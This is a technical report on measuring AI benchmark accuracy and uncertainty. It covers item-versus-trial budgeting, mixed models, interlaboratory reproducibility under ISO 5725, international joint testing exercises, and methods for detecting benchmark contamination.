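Asking 1,000 questions once gives a far better estimate of generalised accuracy than asking 200 questions five times, which produces the same number of answers, but someone has to write and check the extra 800 questions. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of trials per question that gives the most precision for a fixed budget, √(W × cost of a question / (B × cost of a trial)). If a checked benefits question costs $50 and an answer costs 50 cents, the best number is about six trials per question.

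To plan a comparison, the team also has to choose the smallest difference worth detecting and how sure it wants to be of detecting it. Miller gives a formula for this. For an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of items is

n = 7.85 × (2B(1 − r) + 2W/K) / 0.03²

With five trials, this comes to about 470 questions if the correlation is 0.9 and about 990 if it is 0.7. Miller's example uses different assumptions and needs 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for a new benchmark. Many popular benchmarks are much smaller. He calculates that with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond, running ten trials instead of one would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5.

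*B* and *W* vary a lot between tests, so a team should run a small pilot before relying on anyone else's values. In Zhou and colleagues' study, models got the same result on all five runs for about 80% of the problems. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark on the use of a chemistry simulator, reports that GPT-5.1 switched between right and wrong on 118 of 200 questions over four runs. Repeating the test would help much more in the second case.

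Miller advises against removing the within-item variance by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model nearly always give its most likely answer. The model may then always be right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. This moves the variation from *W* into *B*, where repetition can't reduce it. The setting also changes the system, so the score may not apply to the system claimants will use.

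### Mixed models from the beginning

The methods so far need only averages and variances. Keller and colleagues also try a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), a statistical method common in other sciences but rare in AI evaluation. Here, "system" refers to the AI and "mixed model" to the statistical method.

A simple mixed model gives each system an ability, *a*, and each item a difficulty, *d*. The chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between them:

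P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The curve turns any gap into a probability between 0 and 1. A gap of zero gives 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of −2 gives 12%. Suppose two chatbots have abilities of 1 and 2. On an easy question with a difficulty of −1, their chances of answering correctly are 88% and 95%. On a harder question with a difficulty of 1, they are 50% and 73%. The same difference in ability raises the chance of a correct answer by 7 percentage points on the easy question and 23 on the harder one. An overall average would not show this.

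The method is "linear" because it subtracts an item's difficulty from a system's ability, and "generalised" because the curve adapts the result to right-or-wrong answers. It is "mixed" because it treats systems and items differently. The evaluator is interested in these particular systems, so the method estimates a separate ability for each one (a fixed effect). The items stand for a larger population, so the method treats their difficulties as random draws (random effects), usually from a bell curve, and estimates how widely the difficulties vary.

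Software finds the abilities, difficulties and spread of difficulties that best fit all the answers at once. It then calculates a system's generalised accuracy by averaging the chance of success over the whole distribution of difficulties. This average can differ noticeably from the chance of success on an item of average difficulty. For example, a system with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance on an item with a difficulty of zero, but its generalised accuracy is about 65% if difficulties have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2.

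The added precision comes from added assumptions. If they fail, the interval can be narrow and wrong. Four of them matter most in this simple version:

- **Answers are independent once ability and difficulty are known.** This fails when several questions concern the same invented claimant, because a chatbot that misreads the claimant's situation may get them all wrong. The interval is then too narrow. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who use AI, recommends treating such a group as one unit.
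- **Difficulties follow a bell curve.** If half the questions are trivial and half nearly impossible, a single curve puts too many in the middle, and the estimate of generalised accuracy may be off.
- **An item is equally hard for every system of the same ability.** A chatbot trained on one state's rules may find that state's questions easy and the others hard. The mixed model would blur this into one ability.
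- **A weak system can score close to zero.** On a four-option question, guessing gives 25%. Versions with an extra guessing parameter exist for this reason.

Evaluators can check some of this by generating artificial results from the fitted mixed model and comparing them with the real ones. If every chatbot gets the same 60 of the 200 questions right, but the artificial results typically contain only 20 questions that every chatbot gets right, the assumed difficulties are wrong. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026), which fits a larger mixed model to 29,923 results from AI agents, includes such checks. Evaluators can also generate results from known abilities and difficulties and see whether the software recovers those values, as *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) does for coding agents.

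Recovery can be poor when there are few systems. Item response theory, the branch of psychometrics that uses the same kind of curve, was developed for exams with many candidates and relatively few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few systems and many questions. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested four estimation tools under 18,000 simulated conditions. The traditional tools could be too slow for large benchmarks, and the faster ones could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few systems or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. *Model or Scaffold?* cites their finding that 30 test takers are too few to recover the properties of items well.

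### What NIST found with 22 models

Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models. They used three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages).

NIST's online summary of the report compares three methods. The simple average divides the standard deviation of the results by √*n*. The "regression-free" method uses several trials per item and formulas like those above. The third is the mixed model. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods gave similar accuracies, but the intervals differed in width.

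| Target | Widest interval | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple average (much too wide) | – | Regression-free |
| Generalised accuracy | Simple average (valid) | Regression-free | Mixed model |

The simple average is therefore a valid but inefficient way to estimate generalised accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, it overstates the uncertainty because it counts differences in item difficulty as chance. Some pairs of models, like the two chatbots in the example, differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

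By these estimates, chemistry questions were harder for the models than physics or biology questions. GPQA-Diamond's question writers had labelled each question by level, from hard undergraduate to expert, but these labels were only weakly related to difficulty for the models. The three levels had nearly the same median difficulty, and difficulty varied most among the undergraduate questions. NIST suggests that people and models may find different questions hard, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people. In either case, a team that uses the writers' labels to balance its questions cannot assume that their difficulty is balanced for AI.

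The estimated difficulty of any single question deserves some caution because it is based on only 22 models. Wang similarly objects that a few trials are not enough to show that a particular question is flawed when a system's answers vary a lot from trial to trial. Patterns across many questions, such as the one for chemistry, are probably more reliable. An unusual estimate for one question is still a good reason for an expert to check its answer key.

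An average score leaves out how much performance varies between trials and between questions. In BIG-Bench Hard, for example, a set of models averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which requires the model to decide whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent from one trial to the next on the penguin questions than on the fallacies, but their performance varied more between questions.

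This is partly because *B* and *W* must add up to 0.83 × 0.17, or about 0.14, at an accuracy of 83%, so if one is larger the other must be smaller. Suppose, for illustration, that *B* is 0.11 and *W* is 0.03 on one task, and 0.04 and 0.10 on another. With 200 items and one trial each, the standard error of generalised accuracy is 2.6 points on both tasks. With five trials, it falls to 2.4 points on the first and 1.7 on the second. Money is better spent on repeated trials for tasks like Formal Fallacies, and on new questions for tasks like Penguins in a Table.

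NIST's centre for advanced AI already uses a related approach in its published evaluations. It combines results from several benchmarks into one capability score, using a method inspired by item response theory that treats AI models as students and tasks as exam questions. NIST gave the Chinese model Kimi K3 a wider uncertainty interval for cyber capability than other models because its estimate came from a single benchmark with 41 tasks.

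### What the margin of error leaves out

Generalised accuracy refers to a population of similar items, but benchmark questions are rarely a random sample from any population. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent problems from a programming website and acknowledge that treating them as a random draw is an idealisation. GPQA-Diamond contains the questions that its authors could collect and chose to keep. For such benchmarks, the interval describes a population that nobody can list, and a critic can reasonably ask what "similar" means. The benefits office could instead draw 200 questions at random from last year's enquiries. The interval would then apply to those enquiries, though not to next year's if the rules change.

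Items that share a source provide less information than the same number of independent items. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied GSM-Symbolic, which creates variants of school maths problems from templates. A small model's score on 100 problems had a standard deviation between draws of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from only ten. Intervals that ignored the templates were the same width in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the target score about half the time instead of 95%.

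The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), where *V* is the number of items per source and ρ (rho) is the correlation between items from the same source. If the office's 200 questions came from 40 invented claimants with five questions each, and ρ was 0.5, the standard error of 2.8 points would become 4.9. Qiu also found that you can't estimate ρ from a benchmark with very few sources, but you often can from earlier results on the same kind of items.

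Small tests need different formulas. The 1.96 multiplier relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), which guarantees that an average has a roughly bell-shaped distribution only for large samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that CLT-based intervals are generally too narrow on small benchmarks. The failure is most obvious at the extremes. If a chatbot answers all 20 questions on a test correctly, the CLT formula gives 100% ± 0, while the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives they recommend, runs from 84% to 100%.

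If an AI judge scores the answers, its errors add uncertainty that more questions cannot remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) examined four sets of questions scored this way. On three of them, adding a second judge to a 30-question test improved reliability more than adding any number of questions while keeping one judge.

A narrow interval is not evidence that a score is valid, because a chatbot that has memorised the answers could score 95% ± 1. The interval also doesn't cover differences between laboratories unless several of them contributed results.

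### What a standard could require

The International Network's current guidance recommends running several trials per item, calculating how many items are needed, and reporting a standard error or interval with every result. Its instruction on uncertainty does not specify which accuracy the interval should describe, so two evaluators could follow it and report 70% ± 1.5 and 70% ± 5.6 for the same chatbot.

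A measurement standard could close this gap by requiring evaluators to report:

- whether the target is benchmark accuracy or generalised accuracy and, if it is generalised, what population the items represent and how the evaluators chose them
- the number of items, trials per item and separate sources
- the estimates of *B* and *W*, and the formula or software behind the interval
- for any claim that one system is better, the average difference item by item, with its own interval
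- the score on every trial of every item

The main entry for the example would take one line: "70% on 200 items, five trials each; standard error 0.8 points for these items and 2.8 for similar items; *B* = 0.15, *W* = 0.06." A reader could use it to work out the standard errors for ten trials per item or for 500 items.

Item scores are the most valuable requirement because they let other people redo the analysis and compare the tested systems with later ones. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that releasing them should be mandatory, and *Every Eval Ever* (2026) offers a common file format and a public collection of results. A testbed with secret questions could still publish the scores under anonymous item numbers, as long as it used the same numbers for every system.

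A standard should probably not require mixed models yet. The regression-free formulas need fewer assumptions, work for a single system and can be calculated in a spreadsheet. Evaluators who want narrower intervals could also report a mixed model and their checks of its assumptions. A noticeable difference between the two methods' accuracy estimates would be a reason to investigate the items before publishing either estimate.

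## Repeated runs and comparisons between laboratories

A laboratory can estimate from its own results how much its score would change if it ran a test again. Finding out whether it does something differently from other laboratories, such as cutting answers off earlier, requires several laboratories to test the same system. Each has to run the test more than once, because otherwise a difference between their scores could be ordinary variation between runs.

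### Repeating a test in one laboratory

The most detailed study of repeated runs, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic as AI agents. It used two benchmarks, GAIA (165 tasks for a general assistant) and τ-bench's airline customer-service tasks. The study updates the 14-model evaluation that the same team drew on for its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*.

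The team ran every task five times. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so that the remaining variation would come from causes such as rounding errors that depend on how busy the server is. They also reworded the instructions, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent how confident it was. From the results they calculated twelve metrics in four groups:

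| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcome, choice of actions, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Tool failures, changed formats, reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score (which combines the two) |
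| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of tasks without violations, severity of violations |

Outcome consistency shows how these metrics differ from accuracy. For each task, it equals (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four succeed and 0.04 if three succeed. An agent that always passes the same 70% of tasks and fails the rest therefore scores 1, while an agent with a 70% chance of passing each task would score 0.16 over many runs.

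Chance inflates the consistency score when there are few runs. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0, but its expected score is 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten. Two laboratories using different numbers of runs would therefore get different scores for the same agent, so a standard would have to set the number of runs or correct for it.

The updated results still show reliability lagging behind accuracy. Across models released in the 24 months to mid-2026, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and rewording the instructions often hurt their performance more than a failing tool did. Newer models were, however, better calibrated and broke fewer rules.

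The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. It leaves out safety because an average would hide rare but serious failures. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness metrics, so part of the average had little room to rise. The consistency results are better evidence that reliability has lagged, because consistency had plenty of room to improve but improved little. The team used only one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools) for each benchmark. Models released since mid-2026 may also behave differently.

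Faulty answer keys distort predictability, as the team told NIST, but they affect consistency much less. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, so Rabanser and colleagues used the other 26. Suppose an agent says it is 90% confident on each of 50 tasks and gets 45 right. It is perfectly calibrated, so its calibration score is 1. If a faulty key marks ten of its correct answers wrong, its measured accuracy falls to 70% and its calibration score to 0.8, although the agent hasn't changed. Its consistency may not change either, because an agent that gives the same correct answer five times will fail five times under a wrong key. Removing the faulty tasks did not reliably improve consistency, which fits this pattern.

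Repeated runs can also reverse a conclusion. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for testing models for particular applications, reports a difference between two set-ups of +23.3 percentage points in one repetition and −9.3 in another, under nominally identical conditions. A laboratory that had stopped after the first repetition would have recommended a set-up without good evidence, and possibly the wrong one. The cost of repetition is an obstacle, and UK AISI has released an open-source tool, optstop, that keeps running the tasks with uncertain results and stops once an estimate is precise or stable enough.

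### The ISO 5725 model

Other fields already have a standard design for comparing laboratories. The ISO 5725 series specifies how to conduct such studies and how to analyse them, as *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725* (2026) explains. Every laboratory measures identical objects by the same written method, several times each. *Statistical evaluation of measurement precision in linear dose-response relationships via interlaboratory studies* (2026) sets out the basic model:

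result = μ + L + E

Here μ is the general average, L is the amount by which one laboratory tends to be high or low, and E is the error that changes from run to run. The variance of E is the repeatability variance, and the variance of L is the between-laboratory variance. Their sum is the reproducibility variance:

σ_R² = σ_L² + σ_r²

Suppose several laboratories test the benefits chatbot on the same 200 questions. With three trials of each question and the within-item variance assumed earlier, the repeatability standard deviation σ_r is about 1 point. If the between-laboratory standard deviation σ_L is 3 points, the reproducibility standard deviation σ_R is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2 points. The difference between two independent results has a standard deviation √2 times as large, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that should contain 95% of differences:

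| Comparison | Standard deviation of each result | 95% of differences are below |
|---|---|---|
| Two runs in one laboratory | 1.0 points | 2.8 points |
| One run in each of two laboratories | 3.2 points | 8.8 points |
| Average of ten runs in each of two laboratories | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| One run in each, after a revision halves σ_L | 1.8 points | 5.0 points |

Two laboratories could therefore report 70% and 79% for the same chatbot even if neither made an identifiable mistake. Ten times as many runs would hardly narrow the gap, because repetition reduces only the effect of σ_r. Halving the differences between laboratories, perhaps with clearer instructions, would narrow it a lot.

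In a pilot with three laboratories and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a method would fail the five-point limit suggested earlier about half the time by chance. The limit makes more sense as a target for the revised method in the last row, where results from any two laboratories should be within five points of each other 95% of the time.

Organisers have to estimate σ_L from the results. *Metric Hub* (2026), a catalogue of data-quality metrics for medical AI, gives the formula, in which *n* is the number of runs per laboratory:

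σ_R² = variance of the laboratories' averages + (1 − 1/n) × σ_r²

Suppose five laboratories each run the test four times and their averages are 75, 76, 78, 80 and 81. The variance of these averages is 6.5. If σ_r is 1 point, σ_R² is 6.5 + 0.75 = 7.25, so σ_R is about 2.7 points. Subtracting σ_r² leaves 6.25 for the between-laboratory variance, so σ_L is 2.5 points. This estimate is imprecise because it comes from only five laboratories. If laboratory effects follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for σ_L runs from about 1.4 to 7.3 points.

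The model assumes that run-to-run error is about the same in every laboratory. ISO 5725 includes Cochran's and Mandel's tests, which flag laboratories with unusual averages or an unusual spread. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018) used these tests to compare laboratories that measured porous elastic materials. ISO 5725 is meant for a single method, but the laboratories used different techniques, so the spread between them also includes differences between techniques, a flaw shared by many comparisons of AI scores.

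Some of the assumptions fit AI less well. Laboratories that use the same hosting company or evaluation software will share its faults, so their errors are not independent. The basic model is also meant for measured quantities, but individual answers are usually right or wrong. *A model and method for analyzing the precision of binary measurement methods* (2020) uses the beta-binomial distribution for pass-or-fail results, which lets the chance of a pass vary between laboratories.

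The term "reproducibility variance" can mislead because in Gauge R&R, another common type of study, it means only the between-laboratory part, which is 9 instead of 10 in the chatbot example. ISO 5725 distinguishes precision, the agreement between results, from trueness, the distance between their average and an accepted reference value. An interlaboratory study of an AI benchmark can estimate precision but usually not trueness, because AI evaluation has no reference value comparable to the certified kilogram.

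### The International Network's joint exercises

The International Network has run three joint testing exercises, and in each it looked for reasons why scores differ. In the first, between October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The Network, then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, described the results in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

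On GSM8K, the set of school maths problems, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore got 89.9%, compared with 94.8% for the UK and 96.4% for the US. The teams shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together, and found that their software extracted final answers differently and that their limits on answer length differed. After the correction, Singapore's score was 96.2%.

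The standard deviation between the three scores fell from 3.4 points to 0.9. With only three laboratories, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate, so the drop alone would be weak evidence of improvement. The stronger evidence is that the teams found a specific cause, and fixing it closed the gap. The teams also met every week during the testing, and laboratories working only from a written method would probably have disagreed more.

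For SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts. Scores for how well the answers matched the reference answers ranged from 73.3 with the UK's basic instructions to 82.7 with the US's detailed ones, which also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Only the US ran a third benchmark, in fourteen languages. Afterwards, the institutes discussed registering their methods in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results.

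The second exercise, in February 2025, covered safeguards in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore ran Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on prompts about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (attempts to trick a model out of its safeguards). Japan then reran the Japanese tests and Australia reran the Mandarin ones, with the same test settings but a slightly different computing environment. Of all the exercises, this one came closest to the ISO 5725 design, but it involved only two laboratories per language.

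People also had to judge whether each response was acceptable. The Korean team reported substantial disagreement among four reviewers, and reviewers sometimes changed their minds on a second reading. An AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of responses in Japanese and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. The Japanese team pointed out that reviewers could see the automated verdicts as they worked, which might have influenced their marking. In the next exercise, the organisers kept those verdicts on a separate sheet.

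The third exercise tested AI agents and had two parts. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which had 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests once on each of two anonymised models, and the participating institutes marked the results in their own languages. The larger closed model behaved safely on about 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller open one on about 23%.

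This arrangement makes it hard to compare languages. Some annotators forced every case into pass or fail, while others were more willing to choose "not applicable". The pass rate is the number of passes divided by the number of all tasks, so an institute that used "not applicable" more often would report a lower rate for the same behaviour. Differences in pass rate between languages may therefore partly reflect differences in how the annotators marked. Australia, Japan and Korea checked Singapore's marking of the English results, but this helps only with English.

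For the cybersecurity part, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two other anonymised open models. The tasks came from Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking exercises, and InterCode, a set of 79 mostly easier ones. The baseline was a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then varied different settings, normally keeping the rest constant. Kenya, Canada and Korea helped analyse the results.

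This design is good for studying settings, but not differences between laboratories. The main statistical analysis has terms for the model, task, temperature, prompt, tools and tokens, but none for the institute that ran the test. If one institute's computers were set up slightly differently, the effect could be mistaken for that of the setting the institute was varying. The analysis used a beta-binomial model, so the team could have added a term for the institute quite easily with the right data.

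### The UK–US evaluations

The UK and US institutes have also evaluated models together outside the Network's exercises. UK AISI lists joint evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a joint evaluation of a model released that July.

The institutes used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit weaknesses in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model at hacking. In the simulated attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged 28.5 steps. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, within a limit of 100 million tokens.

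The assessment pools the results from the UK and US institutes instead of reporting them separately. Readers can see how Kimi K3 compares with other models, but not whether the two institutes would have got the same score independently. Pooling was reasonable for an assessment that had to come out within a week of the model's release, but a joint evaluation reported this way is not evidence of reproducibility.

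None of these projects was designed to estimate between-laboratory variance, but a fairly simple study could do so. At least five laboratories would get the same files for an open-weight model and the same written method. Each would run the full test four times and submit its results before seeing anyone else's. They would then compare logs, revise the method and repeat the study, preferably with some new laboratories. For the chatbot test, one round would produce 12,000 answers. At 50 cents each, these would cost $6,000, and staff time would cost much more.

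### Where the differences come from

The exercises give some idea of how much each part of a test's set-up matters:

| What changed | Test | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction of answers and limits on their length | Llama-3.1 405B on GSM8K | 6.3 points |
| Prompt | Two hacking agents on InterCode | 1 to 6 points lower with alternative prompts |
| Temperature, from 0.55 to 1.15 | The same agents | Significantly worse at high settings for one, no clear effect for the other |
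| Python tool removed | The same agents on InterCode | Slightly lower success, but about 13 and 120 times the tokens |
| Token limit doubled to 5 million | The same agents | Almost none |
| Same retrieved text marked again | An AI judge in *Beyond Leaderboards* | 0.49 and 0.41 on the same measure |

Some of these effects may be due to chance. The combined analysis of the hacking agents, for example, found no significant effect from the prompts. The results also depend on the system. Korea varied the temperature of a different agent from 0 to 1 in the fraud and leakage tests, with five runs at each setting, and found no significant difference. The token limit may matter more for stronger models that can use the extra tokens. People writing a standard therefore can't assume that a setting is harmless just because it made no difference for one model.

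Removing a tool had little effect on success rates because the agents found ways around it. Without the Python tool, for example, they ran Python from the command line. A laboratory that compared only success rates would have missed the much higher cost.

Faults in the test environment are another cause. A keyword search found signs of trouble, such as missing files or failed connections, in 13% of failed InterCode attempts for one agent and 40% for the other. The search doesn't prove that these problems caused the failures, but in one task, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py". Every laboratory using that version of the task would face the same mistake, so their scores could agree closely and still be too low.

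Hardware and hosting can change scores even when every setting is the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that answers vary even at a temperature of zero because of how providers batch requests. Providers may also store the model's weights at lower precision to save money. Like Epoch AI, the Network recommends checking a small run against published scores, and it advises evaluators to investigate any large gap.

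Results can also differ between runs because a provider has updated a hosted model without notice. Laboratories can partly guard against this by running a small fixed set of questions at the start and end of a study, both on the hosted model and on an open-weight model whose files cannot change. If only the hosted model's score moves by more than its usual variation, the provider has probably changed something.

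Reporting mistakes can mislead readers even when the testing was careful. In the detailed results of the third exercise, higher temperatures worsened Model E's performance and left Model F's largely unaffected. The official summary, UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, swaps the two models, as does the full report's list of key findings. Someone choosing settings from the summary would tune the wrong model. Publishing the scores for each run would let readers catch this kind of error.

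### Uniform prompts or the best prompt for each model

A standard that fixes every setting may improve agreement between laboratories but understate what a model can do, because different models respond best to different prompts. On SQuAD2.0, for example, if a standard had required the UK's basic instructions, all three institutes might have agreed on a score of about 73, even though the same model could reach almost 83 with better instructions. Such underestimates matter most in tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score can give false reassurance.

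The usual reply is to fix the scoring and document the elicitation, meaning the effort to get the best performance out of a model. The International Network, for example, recommends in its guidance that evaluators always mark answers with the same criteria and graders, but standardise prompts and settings to a degree that depends on what they want to learn. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* likewise distinguishes tests of a model's best performance from tests of how it would perform in expected use.

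In the Kimi K3 assessment, for example, the institutes switched off the system-level safeguards on closed US models to measure the most those models could do, and disclosed that they had done so. The scores are therefore informative about capability, but they don't describe the versions the public can use.

Even if two laboratories record everything they did, one that spends two weeks improving its prompts will usually get a higher score than one that spends an afternoon. A standard for best performance should therefore also set a budget for elicitation, such as 20 prompts tried on a separate set of practice questions. In an interlaboratory study, each laboratory would then have to repeat the search for a good prompt, and their results would differ partly because of skill. The differences between laboratories would probably be larger than for a fixed prompt, and the standard should report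 them separately.

For many practical tests, a simpler solution is to let the prompt differ between models but have every laboratory use the same prompt for a given model. The benefits office could let each supplier write the instructions for its own chatbot, using practice questions that are not in the test. Those instructions would become part of the written method, and every laboratory would use them unchanged and mark all the answers in the same way. Each chatbot would get a fair chance to perform well, and the laboratories could still find out how closely their results agree.

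## Blind tests on undisclosed data

Laboratories that follow the same method can agree closely on a score that is too high because of contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a system's training data. A blind test guards against contamination by using sequestered data, which developers have never had, but outsiders can't check that data either.

### How researchers detect contamination

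The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test questions. Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers search large public collections of web text instead. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that 27.7% of the entries in MMLU, a popular general-knowledge benchmark, appeared in one such collection. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy, 2026) reports a contamination rate of 13.8%, using a different procedure on a sample of 513 MMLU questions. These differing results suggest that measuring contamination also needs a standard. Text matching can also miss paraphrases and translations.

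Other methods look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. Researchers can hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to fill it in. Knowing the subject rarely helps a model reproduce the exact wording of a wrong option, so a match suggests memorisation. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all guessed the hidden option much less often on newly written questions than on existing benchmarks. They still guessed some of the new ones, perhaps because the options followed a pattern. Another approach uses the probabilities a model assigns to words, but *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) notes that most models offered only through a company's interface do not provide these.

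The strongest evidence comes from models that reproduce the test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) studied four base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations. Each model was given a few solved examples and one test question, then allowed to keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four problems in the programming benchmark HumanEval, with the official solutions and a typo from the original. Across the study, it reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval and 34.6% of GPQA-Main, the larger set from which GPQA-Diamond comes. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1% of HumanEval and none of GPQA-Main.

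If a model reproduces a test question word for word when the question wasn't in its prompt, that is close to proof of contamination. But a model that doesn't do this may still be contaminated, because it can learn from test questions without being able to repeat them exactly. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a paper sceptical of AI, cites a review of 55 studies that found no detection method consistently reliable. A standards body therefore can't certify that a public benchmark is uncontaminated.

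The recitation study also recalculated the scores, marking every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh because ERNIE could probably have solved some of those questions anyway. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.7, and neither figure is a good estimate of how it would do on new problems.

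### Comparing public and fresh questions

Testing the same model on public questions and on equally hard new ones is a better way to measure how much contamination inflates a score. The main problem is matching the difficulty. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also reports scores on 89 public programming tasks and on modified versions of them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5% on the modified versions, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Both models may have memorised the originals, but the modified tasks may also be harder.

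For *CoEval* (2026), researchers added a control by training a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to memorise 200 public science questions from the SciQ benchmark. They then tested this model and GPT-4o mini, which they had not trained, on those questions and on 100 new ones covering the same ability.

| Model | Public questions | Fresh questions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, after memorising the public set | 100% | 74% | −26 points |
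| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | −3.5 points |

GPT-4o mini's scores suggest that the fresh questions were at most slightly harder. The small model's score dropped about 22.5 points more than GPT-4o mini's. This difference is the effect of memorisation, and it was large enough to put the weaker model ahead on the public set.

The control, GPT-4o mini, may also be contaminated. SciQ is old and popular, and the researchers assume that current models trained on it, so contamination could explain part of GPT-4o mini's drop. Its seven-point lead on the fresh questions could be chance, since there were only 100 of them. The 26-point drop is too large for either problem to explain. However, the researchers introduced the contamination deliberately, so the study shows how much damage memorisation can do but not how common it is.

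The effect of contamination in ordinary use varies a lot. *BenchChecker* (2026) reports that removing contaminated cases from two programming benchmarks lowered the success rates of the ten leading entries by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, relative to the original rates. On SWE-bench Verified, the drops were largest for the bugs that take people longest to fix.

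A lower score on a hidden test does not by itself show that a public test was contaminated. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, its V4 Pro model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier. CAISI used a different set of benchmarks, some of them non-public, and put it about eight months behind. V4 Pro trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by 5 points on SWE-bench Verified (74% against 79%) and by 16 on PortBench, CAISI's unpublished programming test (44% against 60%). Contamination of SWE-bench Verified could explain the difference between these gaps, but PortBench may also just separate strong models from weaker ones more clearly, since OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored very close to V4 Pro on both tests (73% and 41%). To measure contamination, a testbed needs a public set and a hidden set that experts have matched for difficulty.

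### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

NIST has long scored systems on withheld data, and in July 2026 it launched a general programme for doing so, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, separately from the centre for advanced AI.

Organisations can take part as *data providers* or *model providers*. A data provider gives NIST an original dataset that others cannot get, along with a meaningful task, and NIST tests leading models on it. The benefits office, for example, could supply last year's enquiries and see how several chatbots handle them without running the tests itself. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data.

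The first three tests all involve images. Lower scores are better on each.

| Test | What the model has to do | Trials | Example model's score (95% interval) | Score for ignoring the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum science | Estimate the chances that a measurement shows no quantum dot, one or two | 641 | 0.27 (0.24–0.30) | At most 0.22 |
| Genomics | Decide whether a list of genetic variants is correct, given an image of DNA sequencing data | 10,000 | 0.56 (0.55–0.57) | 0.50 |
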